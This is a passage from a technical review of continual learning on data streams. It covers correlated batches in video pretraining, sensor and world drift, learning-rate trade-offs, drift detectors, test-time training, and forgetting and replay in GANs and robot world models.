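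With another algorithm, adding the second objective lowered the mean score from 0.48 to 0.28, and subtracting the part repeated across successive gradients left it at 0.24. The score rose to 0.61 only after the researchers also removed the component of the second objective's update that was parallel to the main objective's update. The two objectives conflicted in that case, and making successive gradients less alike did not resolve the conflict.

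### When a whole batch shows the same street

Martinović and colleagues trained on batches of hundreds of frames, so they could test whether the damage comes from similarity between consecutive batches or among the frames within a batch. Their method, StreamMAE, builds on the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. They collected 95 hours of walking-tour footage from 58 videos. Many of their tests use one 12-hour walk through London, sampled at 3.75 frames per second.

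By default, the program keeps a window of 2,048 frames, or about nine minutes, and moves it forward by one frame per update, so each frame stays available for 2,048 updates. Each update uses a random quarter of the window, so a typical frame contributes to about 512 updates even though the system has no long-term store.

As a control, Martinović and colleagues shuffled ImageNet once and fed it through a sliding window in that fixed order. Consecutive batches shared 504 of their 512 images, but the images within a batch were as unrelated as in ordinary shuffling, with the same average similarity of 0.004. A small network trained this way reached 77.4% on ImageNet classification after fine-tuning, the same as one trained with ordinary shuffling.

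Photographs differ from street video in other ways, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the London frames. The last column of the table shows a larger network's score, out of 100, for labelling street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset.

| Order of the London frames | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between consecutive batches | Cityscapes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random batch each time | 0.171 | 0.738 | 67.8 |
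| Shuffled once, then a sliding window | 0.171 | 0.999 | 68.8 |
| Original order, sliding window | 0.665 | 1.000 | 58.2 |

Making consecutive batches almost identical did not hurt performance. Restoring the original order barely changed the similarity between consecutive batches, but it made the readings within each batch more alike, and performance fell by about ten points.

StreamMAE keeps the reconstruction task and changes what the network receives. DataDrop trains on only a random quarter of the window, which reduces the weight of near-duplicates. Random colour changes and random skipping of network layers make it harder for the network to rely on details that persist from frame to frame. For motion-biased cropping, the program measures how much each small patch has changed since the previous frame. It then picks whichever of four candidate regions has changed most, so the crop is more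 likely to contain a passing cyclist than a blank wall. The program does this half of the time and otherwise crops at random.

These changes raised the small network's Cityscapes score from 60.8 to 63.8. DataDrop added 0.5 points, the colour changes and layer skipping together added 1.3, and the cropping added 1.2. On the full 95 hours, DataDrop made no real difference to the larger network, which scored 74.0 with it and 74.3 without.

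On the London walk, the larger network scored 69.0 with StreamMAE and 67.8 with standard MAE trained on the same frames in random order. StreamMAE also roughly matched or beat shuffled training on kitchen recordings, dashcam footage and a head-camera diary of daily life. However, the shuffled runs used the standard recipe without StreamMAE's additions and might have improved with them. The comparison therefore shows that a streaming recipe can match ordinary shuffled training, but not that order no longer matters.

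Collecting frames more often made the results worse. At 15 frames per second instead of 3.75, the network made about four times as many updates from the same walk, and its score fell from 69.0 to 65.2. Adding footage of new streets until the stream lasted 95 hours raised the score to 74.0. For a sensor that takes many readings a second, discarding most of them may therefore be better than training on them all.

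### Why the two explanations disagree

Han and colleagues blame the correlation between successive updates. Their best evidence is a VideoMAE test in which each batch held one clip from each of 512 videos and the next batch held the following clips from the same videos, so clips varied within a batch but consecutive batches were closely related. Accuracy fell to 30.3%, far below the 46.1% reached when the model went through the videos one after another. If near-duplicates within a batch were the only problem, this arrangement should have done little harm.

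In the London test, a single shuffle makes every batch a random sample of the whole walk, so its gradient is a fair estimate however much the batch overlaps with the last one. Han and colleagues instead cut each video of someone handling an object into four clips in order. One batch would therefore contain 512 beginnings of actions and a later one 512 endings, so a batch could be varied but unrepresentative. This might also explain why the same arrangement did much less damage on Kinetics-400, where accuracy fell only from 46.3% to 43.5%. Kinetics-400 is a collection of internet videos, in which the position of a clip probably matters less. Neither team tested this explanation.

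The VideoMAE tests also did not create the condition StreamMAE was designed for, in which each batch is full of near-duplicates. Even when the program went through the videos one by one, a batch of 512 clips came from 128 different recordings. The Venice walk did fill its batches with near-duplicates, but successive batches were also nearly identical, so that result fits both explanations.

Measurements of the gradients narrow the disagreement. Martinović and colleagues found that consecutive gradients of ordinary MAE on the London stream were, on average, weakly opposed, so the orthogonal optimizer had little shared direction to subtract. Its effects were mixed, lowering the small network's Cityscapes score from 61.3 to 58.3 and raising the larger one's from 58.2 to 60.6. Training on a stream therefore does not always produce strongly correlated gradients; that depends on the task and the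 batch.

This may also be why the two video studies came to opposite conclusions about momentum. With a batch size of one, all the repetition is between updates, where momentum adds it up. StreamMAE averages each gradient over hundreds of frames, and it did better with AdamW's usual momentum of 0.9 (69.0) than with none (67.1). A system that updates after every reading is closer to the batch-of-one experiments, while a nightly schedule like that of *The Heart* can avoid most of the problem by shuffling.

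### Which training tasks suffer most

Contrastive learning has the most trouble with near-duplicates. It trains a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar codes, and to give the other images in the batch different ones. If one of those other images shows the same street a quarter of a second later, the loss penalises the network for giving the two similar codes. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 68.7% on ImageNet after training on the London walk and fine-tuning. A network that started from random weights, without training on the walk, reached 71.9%. Nilaksh and colleagues also found that a network learned nothing from a contrastive objective in their Atari tests, but they could use only five stored examples, and contrastive methods usually need very large batches.

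Methods that train a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself are also vulnerable, as DoRA's collapse on the Venice video showed. DINO, the best known of these methods, reached 72.7% after the London walk, barely better than no pretraining. MAE reached 77.1% without any of StreamMAE's changes. MAE scores the reconstruction of each image separately, so a near-duplicate adds little information but doesn't make the correct answer wrong.

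However, MAE returns only one reconstruction of the hidden patches, so it is not a sample generator. After training, the researchers keep only the encoder, which turns an image into internal codes, and fine-tune it to classify photographs, label street scenes or estimate depth. StreamMAE is therefore evidence that a network can learn useful representations from a stream, but it does not show whether a model trained this way could produce realistic and varied samples.

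In *Lifelong Learning of Video Diffusion Models From a Single Video Stream*, Yoo, He and colleagues (2024) tested diffusion models that generate new video continuing a few given frames. The simplest stream was a 28-hour animation of two balls that bounce around and change colour in a fixed cycle. One model trained only on the newest ten frames, moving forward one frame at a time. Its output scored 4.7 for distance from real video, where lower is better, compared with 4.5 for a model trained on shuffled segments. The similarity of consecutive frames therefore had almost no effect on quality.

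The random noise in diffusion training may help here, because it gives the network a different problem at each update even when the frames barely change. The animation is also an unusually easy test, since the balls keep returning to the same positions and colours.

In another version of the animation, the colours shifted steadily over the 28 hours and never returned. The model that trained only on the newest frames scored 357, against 5.8 for shuffled training, because it had lost the earlier colours. On dashcam footage of a drive from Chongqing to Shanghai, newest-frame training scored 323 and shuffled training 15. Orthogonal gradients lowered the newest-frame scores only to 355 for the animation and 294 for the drive, whereas replay brought them almost to the level of shuffled training. For these generators, similarity between frames was a minor problem compared with a stream that never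 returned to earlier content.

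## How quickly should the model follow a changing world?

If a data stream never returns to its earlier content, the model has to keep updating or its output goes out of date. How fast it should update depends on how much of each deviation in the data is noise, and on whether the environment has changed or only the sensor.

### Four kinds of drift

World drift can contradict what a model has learned, which Cossu and colleagues call real drift, or merely add to it, which they call virtual drift. They write about classifiers, but the distinction also applies to a model that predicts the afternoon's temperature from the morning's. If engineers replace the office heating, an equally cold morning leads to a different afternoon temperature, and the model should drop the old pattern. During a record cold spell, the pattern for ordinary days is still correct, so the model should keep it while learning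 the new one. Some changes also recur, as winter does, and Bifet and colleagues found in 2019 that very few methods could handle recurring drift.

*Not all those who drift are lost*, a 2025 study of sensor networks, distinguishes sensor drift from environmental effects on the sensor. For example, afternoon sun falling on a thermometer changes the reading even though neither the air temperature nor the instrument has changed.

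Which sensors report can also change. *Tureis* (2026), which deals with faults in smart homes, distinguishes sensors that stop reporting from those that keep sending wrong values. Suppose a model learns the average of ten sensors, nine in offices at 21°C and one in a server room at 31°C. If the server-room sensor stops reporting, the average falls from 22°C to 21°C, although no room has cooled and the remaining sensors all work.

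Papers on world models, which predict how an environment will develop, use "drift" for a different problem. Many of these models feed each prediction back in as input for the next, so errors can accumulate. If a frozen model adds 0.02°C too much at each ten-minute step, its forecast is 2.9°C too high after a day. This can happen even when the office hasn't changed and the sensor is perfect, and restarting from a fresh reading removes the accumulated error. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this autoregressive drift in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, and consider it the main engineering obstacle to using world models in practice.

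According to *LongForcing* (2026), it can appear in generated video as shifting positions or colours and as growing blur and noise. Some developers train the model on its own imperfect output so that it learns to recover. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem. Progress is hard to compare because, as the survey found, papers use different standards for stability.

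### Why one sensor is not enough

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, gives a short proof that a single sensor cannot separate slow world drift from sensor drift. Write each reading as

y = x + b + n

where x is the true value, b the instrument's bias and n the noise. If x rises by 0.01 per reading, the values of y have exactly the same distribution as if b had risen by 0.01 instead. No test that uses only y can tell the two apart, however much data it has. A larger neural network doesn't help either.

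A second measurement can help distinguish sensor drift from a real change in the world. Klymenko simulated a water tank and a heated vessel, injected thousands of faults and genuine changes, and had a program name the cause of each. With one sensor, the program attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the instrument and labelled 176 as changes in the tank or vessel. When it also received a measurement of how fast the true value was changing, it got 198 of 213 right.

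The second channel works because adding up the rates of change reconstructs the path of the true value. The main sensor's readings stay close to that path when the true value changes, but move away from it when the sensor's bias drifts. Errors in the rates also add up, but more slowly than the drift. If the bias drifts by 0.02 per reading and the typical rate error is 0.05, both in units of the main sensor's noise, then after 100 readings the drift has reached 2 and the accumulated rate error is typically 0.5. After 400 readings, they are 8 and 1.

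A second thermometer in the same room is a simpler option. Both readings rise if the room warms, but the gap between them widens if one thermometer drifts. The gap doesn't show which one is wrong, but adding a third thermometer usually does, unless all three are the same model and age in the same way.

Physical limits can expose sudden faults. If an office can't warm by more than 0.3°C in ten minutes, a jump of 2°C between readings didn't come from the air. A check of this kind raised the share of sudden sensor shifts that Klymenko's program attributed correctly from zero to 99.1%. But the limit has to be realistic. On recorded signals from a water-circulation rig, the background sometimes moved faster than the declared limit, and the program wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 process shifts it detected to the instrument. The check also misses slow drift, which never exceeds the limit.

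Calibration supplies the missing information by exposing the sensor to a known value. A thermometer that reads 0.5°C in ice water has a bias of 0.5°C, regardless of any change in the office's temperature. Each calibration takes a technician's time, so *Not all those who drift are lost* also covers how to schedule calibrations when the sensors in a network drift at different rates.

Whether the model should follow sensor drift depends on its purpose. A model that predicts a thermometer's next reading should include the bias caused by drift, but one that generates plausible room temperatures or controls the heating should not.

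### How large should the gain be?

Even with a perfectly calibrated sensor, the model has to balance lag against noise. Suppose the true value takes a random step with a variance of 0.01 before each reading, the sensor noise has a variance of 1, and the model updates by m ← m + g(reading − m). Let E be the model's mean squared error after an update. The next step of the true value raises it to E + 0.01. The update then keeps a fraction 1 − g of the gap and lets in a fraction g of the new noise. Once the error has settled,

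E = (1 − g)²(E + 0.01) + g²

and solving for E gives

E = [(1 − g)²·0.01 + g²] / [g(2 − g)]

The table shows the result for several gains. The last column gives 2/g − 1, the number of readings whose plain average would be equally noisy.

| Gain g | Mean squared error | Equivalent memory window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 199 readings |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 39 readings |
| 0.095 | 0.095 | 20 readings |
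| 0.2 | 0.13 | 9 readings |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 3 readings |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 reading |

The best gain is about 0.095. At 0.01 the model lags too far behind, and at 0.5 it mostly copies noise. Halving or doubling the best gain raises the error by only about a quarter to a third. Windows behave similarly. A plain average does best here with about 17 readings, which gives an error of 0.11. This is slightly worse than the best gain because the average gives its oldest reading as much weight as its newest.

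A gain that suits one period can be badly wrong in another. If the steps became ten times as large, the best gain would be about 0.62, and a model still using 0.095 would have an error of 4.6 instead of 0.62. If the steps became a tenth as large, the best gain would be about 0.01, and keeping 0.095 would make the error five times as large as it would be with the best gain.

For this model, g is the learning rate. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, derived a similar trade-off for gradient descent on a broader class of problems. After long training, and up to a constant factor, the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones is at most

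ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

Here η is the learning rate, σ² the variance of the gradient noise, Δ the distance the best weights typically move per step, and μ the curvature of the loss. Raising the learning rate increases the noise term and reduces the drift term. When drift is slow relative to noise, the best learning rate is proportional to (Δ/σ)^(2/3), so if the best weights move eight times as far per step, the learning rate should be four times as high.

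In the random-step example, the gain should instead rise almost eightfold, as long as it stays small. The two results differ because random steps partly cancel, whereas the bound also covers steady movement in one direction, where the lag keeps growing.

Cutler and colleagues also found that when drift is slow relative to noise, starting with a high learning rate and lowering it in stages towards the best value, but never to zero, reaches this accuracy faster than keeping the rate constant.

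The mathematics assumes strong convexity, meaning the loss is shaped like a bowl with one best set of weights at the bottom. A deep network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and its loss has no single curvature. One update may also remove much of the error on the current scene, barely change the output for a rare fault, and worsen the output for last month's data. The formulas therefore show whether to raise or lower a network's learning rate when drift or noise increases, but they can't give its value.

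Memory windows are also a looser match for a network, because its weights can keep traces of readings that have left the window.

### A fault slow enough to look normal

Suppose the office stays at a constant temperature while its thermometer drifts upwards by 0.01 noise standard deviations per reading. With g = 0.1, the model falls further behind the readings until each update closes as much of the gap as the next reading opens. That happens when the average surprise, the difference between a reading and the model's estimate just before the update, reaches 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 standard deviations. Individual surprises vary by about one standard deviation, so an alarm that checks them one at a time can barely detect the drift. After 1,000 readings, about a week at one every ten minutes, the thermometer is off by 10 standard deviations and the model by 9.9.

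Alarms that add up surprises can miss slow changes too. In Klymenko's simulations, the slowest drifts moved by 0.02 standard deviations per reading. The gain of the program's tracking filter works out to about 0.044, so the average surprise settles near 0.45. One of the program's alarms, a CUSUM chart, subtracts 0.5 from each surprise before adding it to the total. This keeps ordinary noise from setting off the alarm, but it also stops a drift this slow from accumulating. Fifteen sensor drifts and 40 slow process changes triggered none of the program's detectors.

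A lower gain would make the creep easier to see. At g = 0.01, the average surprise would reach one standard deviation, but the model would follow real changes more slowly. Comparing the model with a frozen copy avoids this tradeoff. After 100 readings, the updated model has moved about 0.9 standard deviations away from the copy, whereas noise alone would typically produce a gap of 0.3.

The comparison is less clear if the office temperature also wanders. With the random steps from the tracking example, the true value typically moves by 1 standard deviation in 100 readings and by 3.2 in 1,000. The fault therefore stands out only after several hundred readings, and even then the frozen copy can't show whether the room or the thermometer changed.

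Someone who can influence the data can exploit the same weakness. Rubinstein and colleagues showed this in 2009 for network monitors that retrain regularly on recent traffic to learn what is normal. An attacker can change the traffic gradually over several rounds of retraining, shifting the baseline until the monitor no longer flags the attack. Each round looks much like the last, so a check that compares only consecutive rounds provides little protection.

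### What drift detectors catch and miss

Some systems look for a change in the data and adjust their memory when they find one. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values and chooses its length automatically. The program splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. For values between 0 and 1, it drops the older part if the averages differ by more than

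ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2h)], where 1/h = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by 0.31 when each part has 100 values, and by 0.11 when each has 1,000. For the office sensor, if its range is 15°C, those thresholds are 4.7°C and 1.6°C. Practical versions usually use a less cautious threshold that accounts for the spread of the data. On a steady stream the window keeps growing, which makes the test more sensitive. After a sudden change the window shrinks so that old data no longer influence the average.

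ADWIN misses any change that doesn't affect the average, such as a sensor becoming noisier in both directions. Users can get around this by having it track a different quantity. Klymenko's program uses the size of the difference between consecutive readings, which rises when a sensor becomes noisier.

The slow fault is harder to detect with ADWIN. If ADWIN tracks the model's prediction errors, their average stays at 0.1 once the model has settled, so there is no further change to detect. Tracking the raw readings would eventually reveal the slow drift, but ordinary changes between morning and afternoon could also trigger the test. Bifet and colleagues therefore consider drift detectors better suited to rapid changes than to subtle, incremental ones.

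Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of readings, for example this week's and last month's. It uses a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two sets X and Y,

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

With a suitable similarity function k, MMD² is zero only if the two underlying distributions are identical. Suppose two neighbouring rooms used to warm and cool together, giving readings of (−1, −1) and (1, 1) relative to their averages. After a change in the ventilation, one warms while the other cools, giving (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each room has the same average and spread as before, so a test on either sensor alone can't detect the change. With k = exp(−distance²/8), the average similarity is 0.684 within each set and 0.607 between them, so MMD² is 0.155.

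To judge whether a value like this could be due to chance, a program can pool the readings, divide them randomly into two new sets many times, and count how often the new value is at least as large as the original. This works when the readings are independent, but sensor readings taken ten minutes apart are not, so random division can produce too many false alarms unless the program keeps longer blocks of readings together.

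MMD can also miss small changes when there are few readings, or when the kernel k measures similarity over the wrong range of distances. The creeping thermometer's readings shift by only 0.06 standard deviations each hour, so comparing consecutive hours may miss the drift, while a comparison with data from before the fault would show the full shift. Neither MMD nor ADWIN identifies the cause of a change.

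### When the last two seconds are enough

Experiments on video show that the best memory can be very short. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with a network that outlines objects in photographs and let it keep learning from unlabelled video. As in MAE, the network reconstructs the hidden part of each frame, here 80%. One gradient step on the reconstruction error then updates the layers that the network also uses to outline objects. Each step draws its examples from the latest 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, and the updated weights carry over to the next frame.

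The table compares this with other ways of training on the test video. Higher scores are better. The first column of results comes from three everyday videos of about five minutes each, and the second comes from short driving videos.

| Training on the test video | Everyday videos | Driving videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen network) | 16.7 | 52.5 |
| All frames, in random order | 33.6 | 51.2 |
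| Current frame only, then reset | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| Latest 16 frames, weights carried over | 37.6 | 54.3 |

Training on recent frames beat training on the whole video, even though the whole-video version had access to future frames and the researchers used the test scores to choose its best stopping point. But on the everyday videos, most of the improvement came from adapting to the current frame alone, and using earlier frames as well added only 2.2 points. On the driving videos, the method improved on the frozen network by less than two points.

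The benefit depends on neighbouring frames being alike. When the researchers shuffled the frames of the driving videos they had used to choose their settings, the method did worse than the frozen network. *StreamTTO*, the depth-estimation system, gives a similar explanation for why carrying weights over helps. On 86% of frames in one test, starting from the previous frame's weights gave a smaller initial gradient than starting from the pretrained weights, so there was usually less to correct.

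Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on the error, proportional to

k²β²d² + σ²/k

where k is the number of frames in the window, d the largest change between consecutive frames, and β a measure of how strongly such a change affects the loss. The noise σ² comes from training on reconstruction when the actual task is outlining objects. A longer window averages out more of this noise but includes frames that may show a different place. The best k is proportional to (σ/(βd))^(2/3), so if the view changes eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long. This is the trade-off that Cutler and colleagues found, with 1/k in the role of the learning rate, and the proof also assumes strong convexity near the best weights.

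The method took 4.1 seconds per frame on an A100 processor, while the camera produced a new frame every tenth of a second. In *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026) cut the processing time to 0.7 seconds per frame and raised the score on the everyday videos from 37.6 to 45.1. They also tested their method on walking-tour videos up to three hours long.

Modi and colleagues' program calculates a surprise score from how badly the network predicted the next frame's pixels and how much its internal code for the current frame differs from its code for the last frame it adapted to. A shaking camera changes many pixels but leaves the code almost the same, so the score stays low. The network updates only when the score is more than one standard deviation above its recent average. If the scores followed a steady bell curve, that would still happen on about one frame in six.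 The researchers also changed the training task from filling in the current frame to predicting the next one, so the selective updates may not account for all of the improvement.

A short memory is the wrong choice after a single lasting change. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for simulated robot-control tasks, then permanently changed how actions affected the environment, for example by delaying them. The program kept all the data it collected after the change and trained the model on random samples from them. After 500 episodes, the model's prediction error was on average 83% lower than the frozen model's, and the best planning score had risen from 0.267 to 0.678 out of 1.

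*AdaJEPA* (2026) does nearly the opposite: it takes one gradient step per transition on a short recent history and resets at every episode. It also recovered substantial planning performance after a change. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the method with the longer memory did better, but their tests did not provide the goal image that AdaJEPA normally plans towards.

The tracking trade-off explains why the best memory differs so much between the two settings. Once the rules of the simulated environment have changed and settled, there is no more drift, and every additional example reduces the noise. In a video from a moving camera, the scene keeps changing, so old frames soon become misleading. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) also warns that methods which adapt during use are often highly sensitive to their settings and to the type of change.

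These results are only indirect evidence about generative models, because they measure how well networks outline objects, predict the effects of actions or plan, rather than whether they can produce realistic and varied samples. Zhang and colleagues also started with an empty memory at the moment the rules changed. On a live stream, a program would have to work out when the old data stopped being relevant, and a slow change has no clear starting point to detect.

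## What does the model forget, and does it stay able to learn?

Old data that looks irrelevant can be needed later, because some conditions return. For example, if an office model trains every night on the last 30 days of data, the last day of summer leaves that window a month into autumn. The model then trains roughly 240 times, over about eight months, with no summer readings.

Over such a period the model can forget what it learned from summer data. After years of training it can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. The two failures have different causes, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

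### How winter changes the prediction for summer

A neural network uses largely the same weights for all its inputs, so an update for one kind of day also changes the output for others. Suppose a small model predicts how many degrees an office warms between morning and afternoon:

warming = a × sunshine + b × occupancy

On a summer day, sunshine and occupancy are both 1 and the office warms by 3°C. On a winter day, sunshine is 0.2, occupancy is 1, and the office warms by 1°C. If the weights on sunshine (a) and occupancy (b) both start at zero, gradient training on summer days takes them to a = 1.5 and b = 1.5, which fits summer exactly. Training on winter days alone then moves them to about 1.35 and 0.73. The model now fits winter exactly, but it predicts 2.1°C of warming for a summer day instead of 3°C.

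The model had enough capacity for both seasons, since a = 2.5 and b = 0.5 fit both. But many pairs of weights fit winter, and gradient descent stops at one near its starting point. If the program alternates summer and winter days, the weights settle at 2.5 and 0.5.

### A GAN's discriminator forgets too

A GAN can forget even when its dataset never changes. The discriminator, the network that tells real data from fakes, trains only against the generator's current output. When that output changes, the discriminator no longer trains on the earlier fakes and may begin to classify them as real.

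Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, demonstrated forgetting with a GAN trained on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator's points bunched together in one small region, a failure known as mode collapse, and then moved around the circle indefinitely. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. A simple GAN trained on handwritten digits was still turning one shape into another after 200,000 steps. A convolutional GAN trained on faces forgot less and produced recognisable faces, but the same type of network never settled when trained on a more varied set of photographs.

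According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), this forgetting lets a collapsed generator return to kinds of output it had dropped. In both studies, though, the dataset always contained real examples of every kind. With a 30-day window, the real data contains no summer readings by winter. If the generator produces one then, the discriminator has no real ones to compare it with and learns to score it as fake. The generator then stops producing summer readings, and nothing in its loss penalises the omission. Neither paper tested a stream, so this is an inference from how GANs train. It would apply to *The Heart* if its memory lasts weeks or months.

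Thanh-Tung and Tran list optimizers with momentum among the methods that can prevent this forgetting, because momentum carries forward gradients that contain information about earlier fakes. But momentum appeared to do harm in the video experiments with a batch size of one, so the right amount for a GAN trained on a live stream is unclear.

### What each remedy keeps, and what it costs

| Remedy | What the system keeps | Main cost | Main weakness |
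|---|---|---|---|
| Stored replay | Real past readings | Storage and privacy | A small memory holds few examples of each condition |
| Generative replay | A model that can regenerate past data | Time to generate and check samples | Errors in the samples enter training |
| Weight penalty | Old weights and the importance of each | About two extra numbers per weight | It can block useful changes |
| Closed-form update | Running sums over all past data | A large matrix | It follows a changed world slowly |

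Storing a building's sensor data for replay takes little space. At four bytes per value, the 691,200 values that *The Heart* collects each day would fill about one gigabyte a year, though video takes far more space.

A program with room for only 30 days of data can save the first 30, then let day t replace a random saved day with probability 30/t. After a year, every day has the same 8% chance of being in memory, so the memory holds seven or eight summer days. A window of the newest 30 days holds none. However, the random sample contains only two or three days from the latest month, so a system that must also follow current conditions needs both kinds of memory.

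Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known weight penalty. It adds a term to the loss on new data:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after training on the old data, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the office example, the summer data give a and b equal importance, so the penalty discourages moving either one from 1.5. Fitting both seasons requires raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1. These changes cancel in the summer prediction, but EWC penalises both because it scores each weight separately.

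The weather-correction network from the earlier section had a similar penalty, but its reference weights were updated with every window. A penalty with changing reference weights slows forgetting but doesn't limit how far the model's weights can eventually drift.

### Calculating the weights exactly

A closed-form method solves for the best weights directly instead of approaching them in small steps. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, used one to predict how a simulated robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Their program turns each state and action into a long list of features φ, most of them zero, and predicts the change in state y as a weighted sum of those features. The best weights for all data so far are

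W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹B, where A = Σφφᵀ and B = Σφyᵀ

The small term I/λ, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable while there is little data. The program adds each new observation to the two sums and can then discard it. In the office example, without the I/λ term, one summer day and one winter day, in either order, are enough to give a = 2.5 and b = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues recalculate only the weights whose features the newest observation activates, because solving for every weight each time would be slow. This keeps the amount of computation per update constant. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total extra error compared with the best fixed weights grows much more slowly than the number of observations.

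They tested the method on Continual Bench, in which a robot arm learns six tasks one after another, such as opening a door and pressing a button. A planner uses the world model to choose the arm's actions. The table gives the average success rate on all six tasks at the end of training.

| World model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Deep network, newest task only | 24.9 |
| Deep network with a weight penalty | 40.0 |
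| Deep network with limited stored replay | 61.8 |
| Deep network with all past data | 73.1 |
| Closed-form updates | 72.9 |

The closed-form model matched the network that kept everything, but the benchmark favors it because Liu and colleagues set all six tasks in one room, at different points, where the same physical rules applied throughout. In a real building, those rules can change. Suppose the old heating warmed the office by 3°C on winter mornings and its replacement warms it by 5°C. After 300 such mornings with the old system and 30 with the new one, a fit that weights every morning equally predicts 3.2°C of warming instead of 5°C.

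Multiplying both sums by 0.99 each day would make the model adapt faster, but by the time summer returned, the last day of the previous summer would keep only 6% of its original weight. The model also works with short lists of positions and returns a single prediction, so the result is weak evidence about generating varied images or sensor readings.

### Which part of an agent forgets?

Replay can protect one part of a system while another part forgets. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained the DreamerV3 agent on four small grid-world tasks in sequence. DreamerV3 combines a world model with an actor, which chooses actions. A replay buffer kept every earlier experience.

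By the end, the agent's score on the second task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. But the world model's ability to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded moments in that task was still at 99% to 106% of its original level. With a frozen copy of the world model, the actor relearned the task in all three runs by imitating the best imagined sequences, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same imagined data failed each time.

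The world model retained its knowledge because the replay buffer kept supplying old data. When Nijjer trained the agent on two tasks without replay, its score on the first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27, and training also overwrote the world model's representations. The experiments used a small agent with about 17 million weights and only three runs per condition.

### Regenerating a robot's past

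World action models predict both the images a robot's cameras will record and the actions the robot should take, so they can generate training examples of tasks they have already learned. Two studies from 2026 used such examples for generative replay, which carries the risks of training a model on its own output.

*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REGEN. When a robot has a new task to learn, REGEN gives the model the written instruction for an old task and a camera image from the new one. The model predicts an action and a future image, uses that image as its next input, and repeats this until it predicts that the task is complete. The researchers then trained the model on ten such sequences per old task, together with real demonstrations of the new task.

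Forgetting here means the share of a task's original success rate that the model later lost. On one set of simulated tasks, with different objects, generated replay reduced forgetting from 82.6% to 26.1%, while stored replay reduced it to 4.8%. On another set, with different goals, forgetting fell from 100% to 44.9%, although a second table in the paper gives 38.7%. On a real robot arm with three tasks, it fell from 96.3% to 60.5%.

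The main limit was autoregressive drift, the build-up of errors in long generated sequences. Image quality fell further with every new task the model learned, and the actions stopped matching the images. In the first stage, 83% of the generated sequences appeared to show success, but only 42% succeeded when the researchers ran the actions in a simulator. When they replayed simulator-rendered sequences instead, forgetting fell to 3.0% and 15.4% on the two sets of tasks, so better generation could close much of the gap.

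Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, corrected the sequences before training on them. Their model kept generating purposeless movement after finishing a task, so a separate vision-language model found the end point and cut off the rest. A program then ran the generated actions in a simulator containing only the robot and compared the resulting motion with the motion in the generated images. Of 40 sequences, it kept the 20 in which the two matched best.

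In a separate test of 400 sequences, 82.5% of the most consistent fifth worked when executed, compared with 41.2% of the least consistent fifth. The next table gives average success on all tasks after the model learned four sets of ten simulated tasks, each set in sequence.

| Training | Final success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| New task only | 12.5 |
| EWC | 13.3 |
| Uncorrected generated replay | 70.4 |
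| Corrected generated replay | 92.7 |
| Stored replay | 94.6 |

The average drop in success on a task after the model had learned it shrank from 80.2 percentage points to 2.3. On a real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich, corrected replay scored 89.5 at the end, compared with 91.8 for stored replay and 28.5 for no replay. Fang and colleagues generated each task's examples once, soon after the model had learned it, and then reused them, so later damage to the model couldn't affect them. This may explain part of the advantage over REGEN. The two teams used different models and measures of forgetting, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

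Generated sequences take about as much space to save as real ones, so the benefit of generating them is that the system doesn't need access to the original data. A building operator who can legally keep the readings has little reason to regenerate them. Both methods also need a written instruction for every old task, and sensor readings don't come with one. A building model could use the date and time instead, if its generator takes them as input.

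Fang and colleagues also measured which abilities survived in the model that trained only on new tasks. After one further task, it retained 8% of its original ability to infer actions from real images but 78% of its score for predicting video. Its videos of old tasks still looked convincing even though the actions no longer worked. An operator who checked only whether a sensor model's output looked plausible could miss a similar failure, such as generated temperatures that stayed realistic but no longer followed the heating settings.

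### Choosing memories without task labels

Robot experiments usually divide training into named tasks. In *Lifelong Scalable Generative System via Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Ye and Bors tested a setting closer to a sensor stream. Their diffusion model received each image once, in batches of 64, with no information about what the images showed or when the subject changed. It could store at most 2,000 images.

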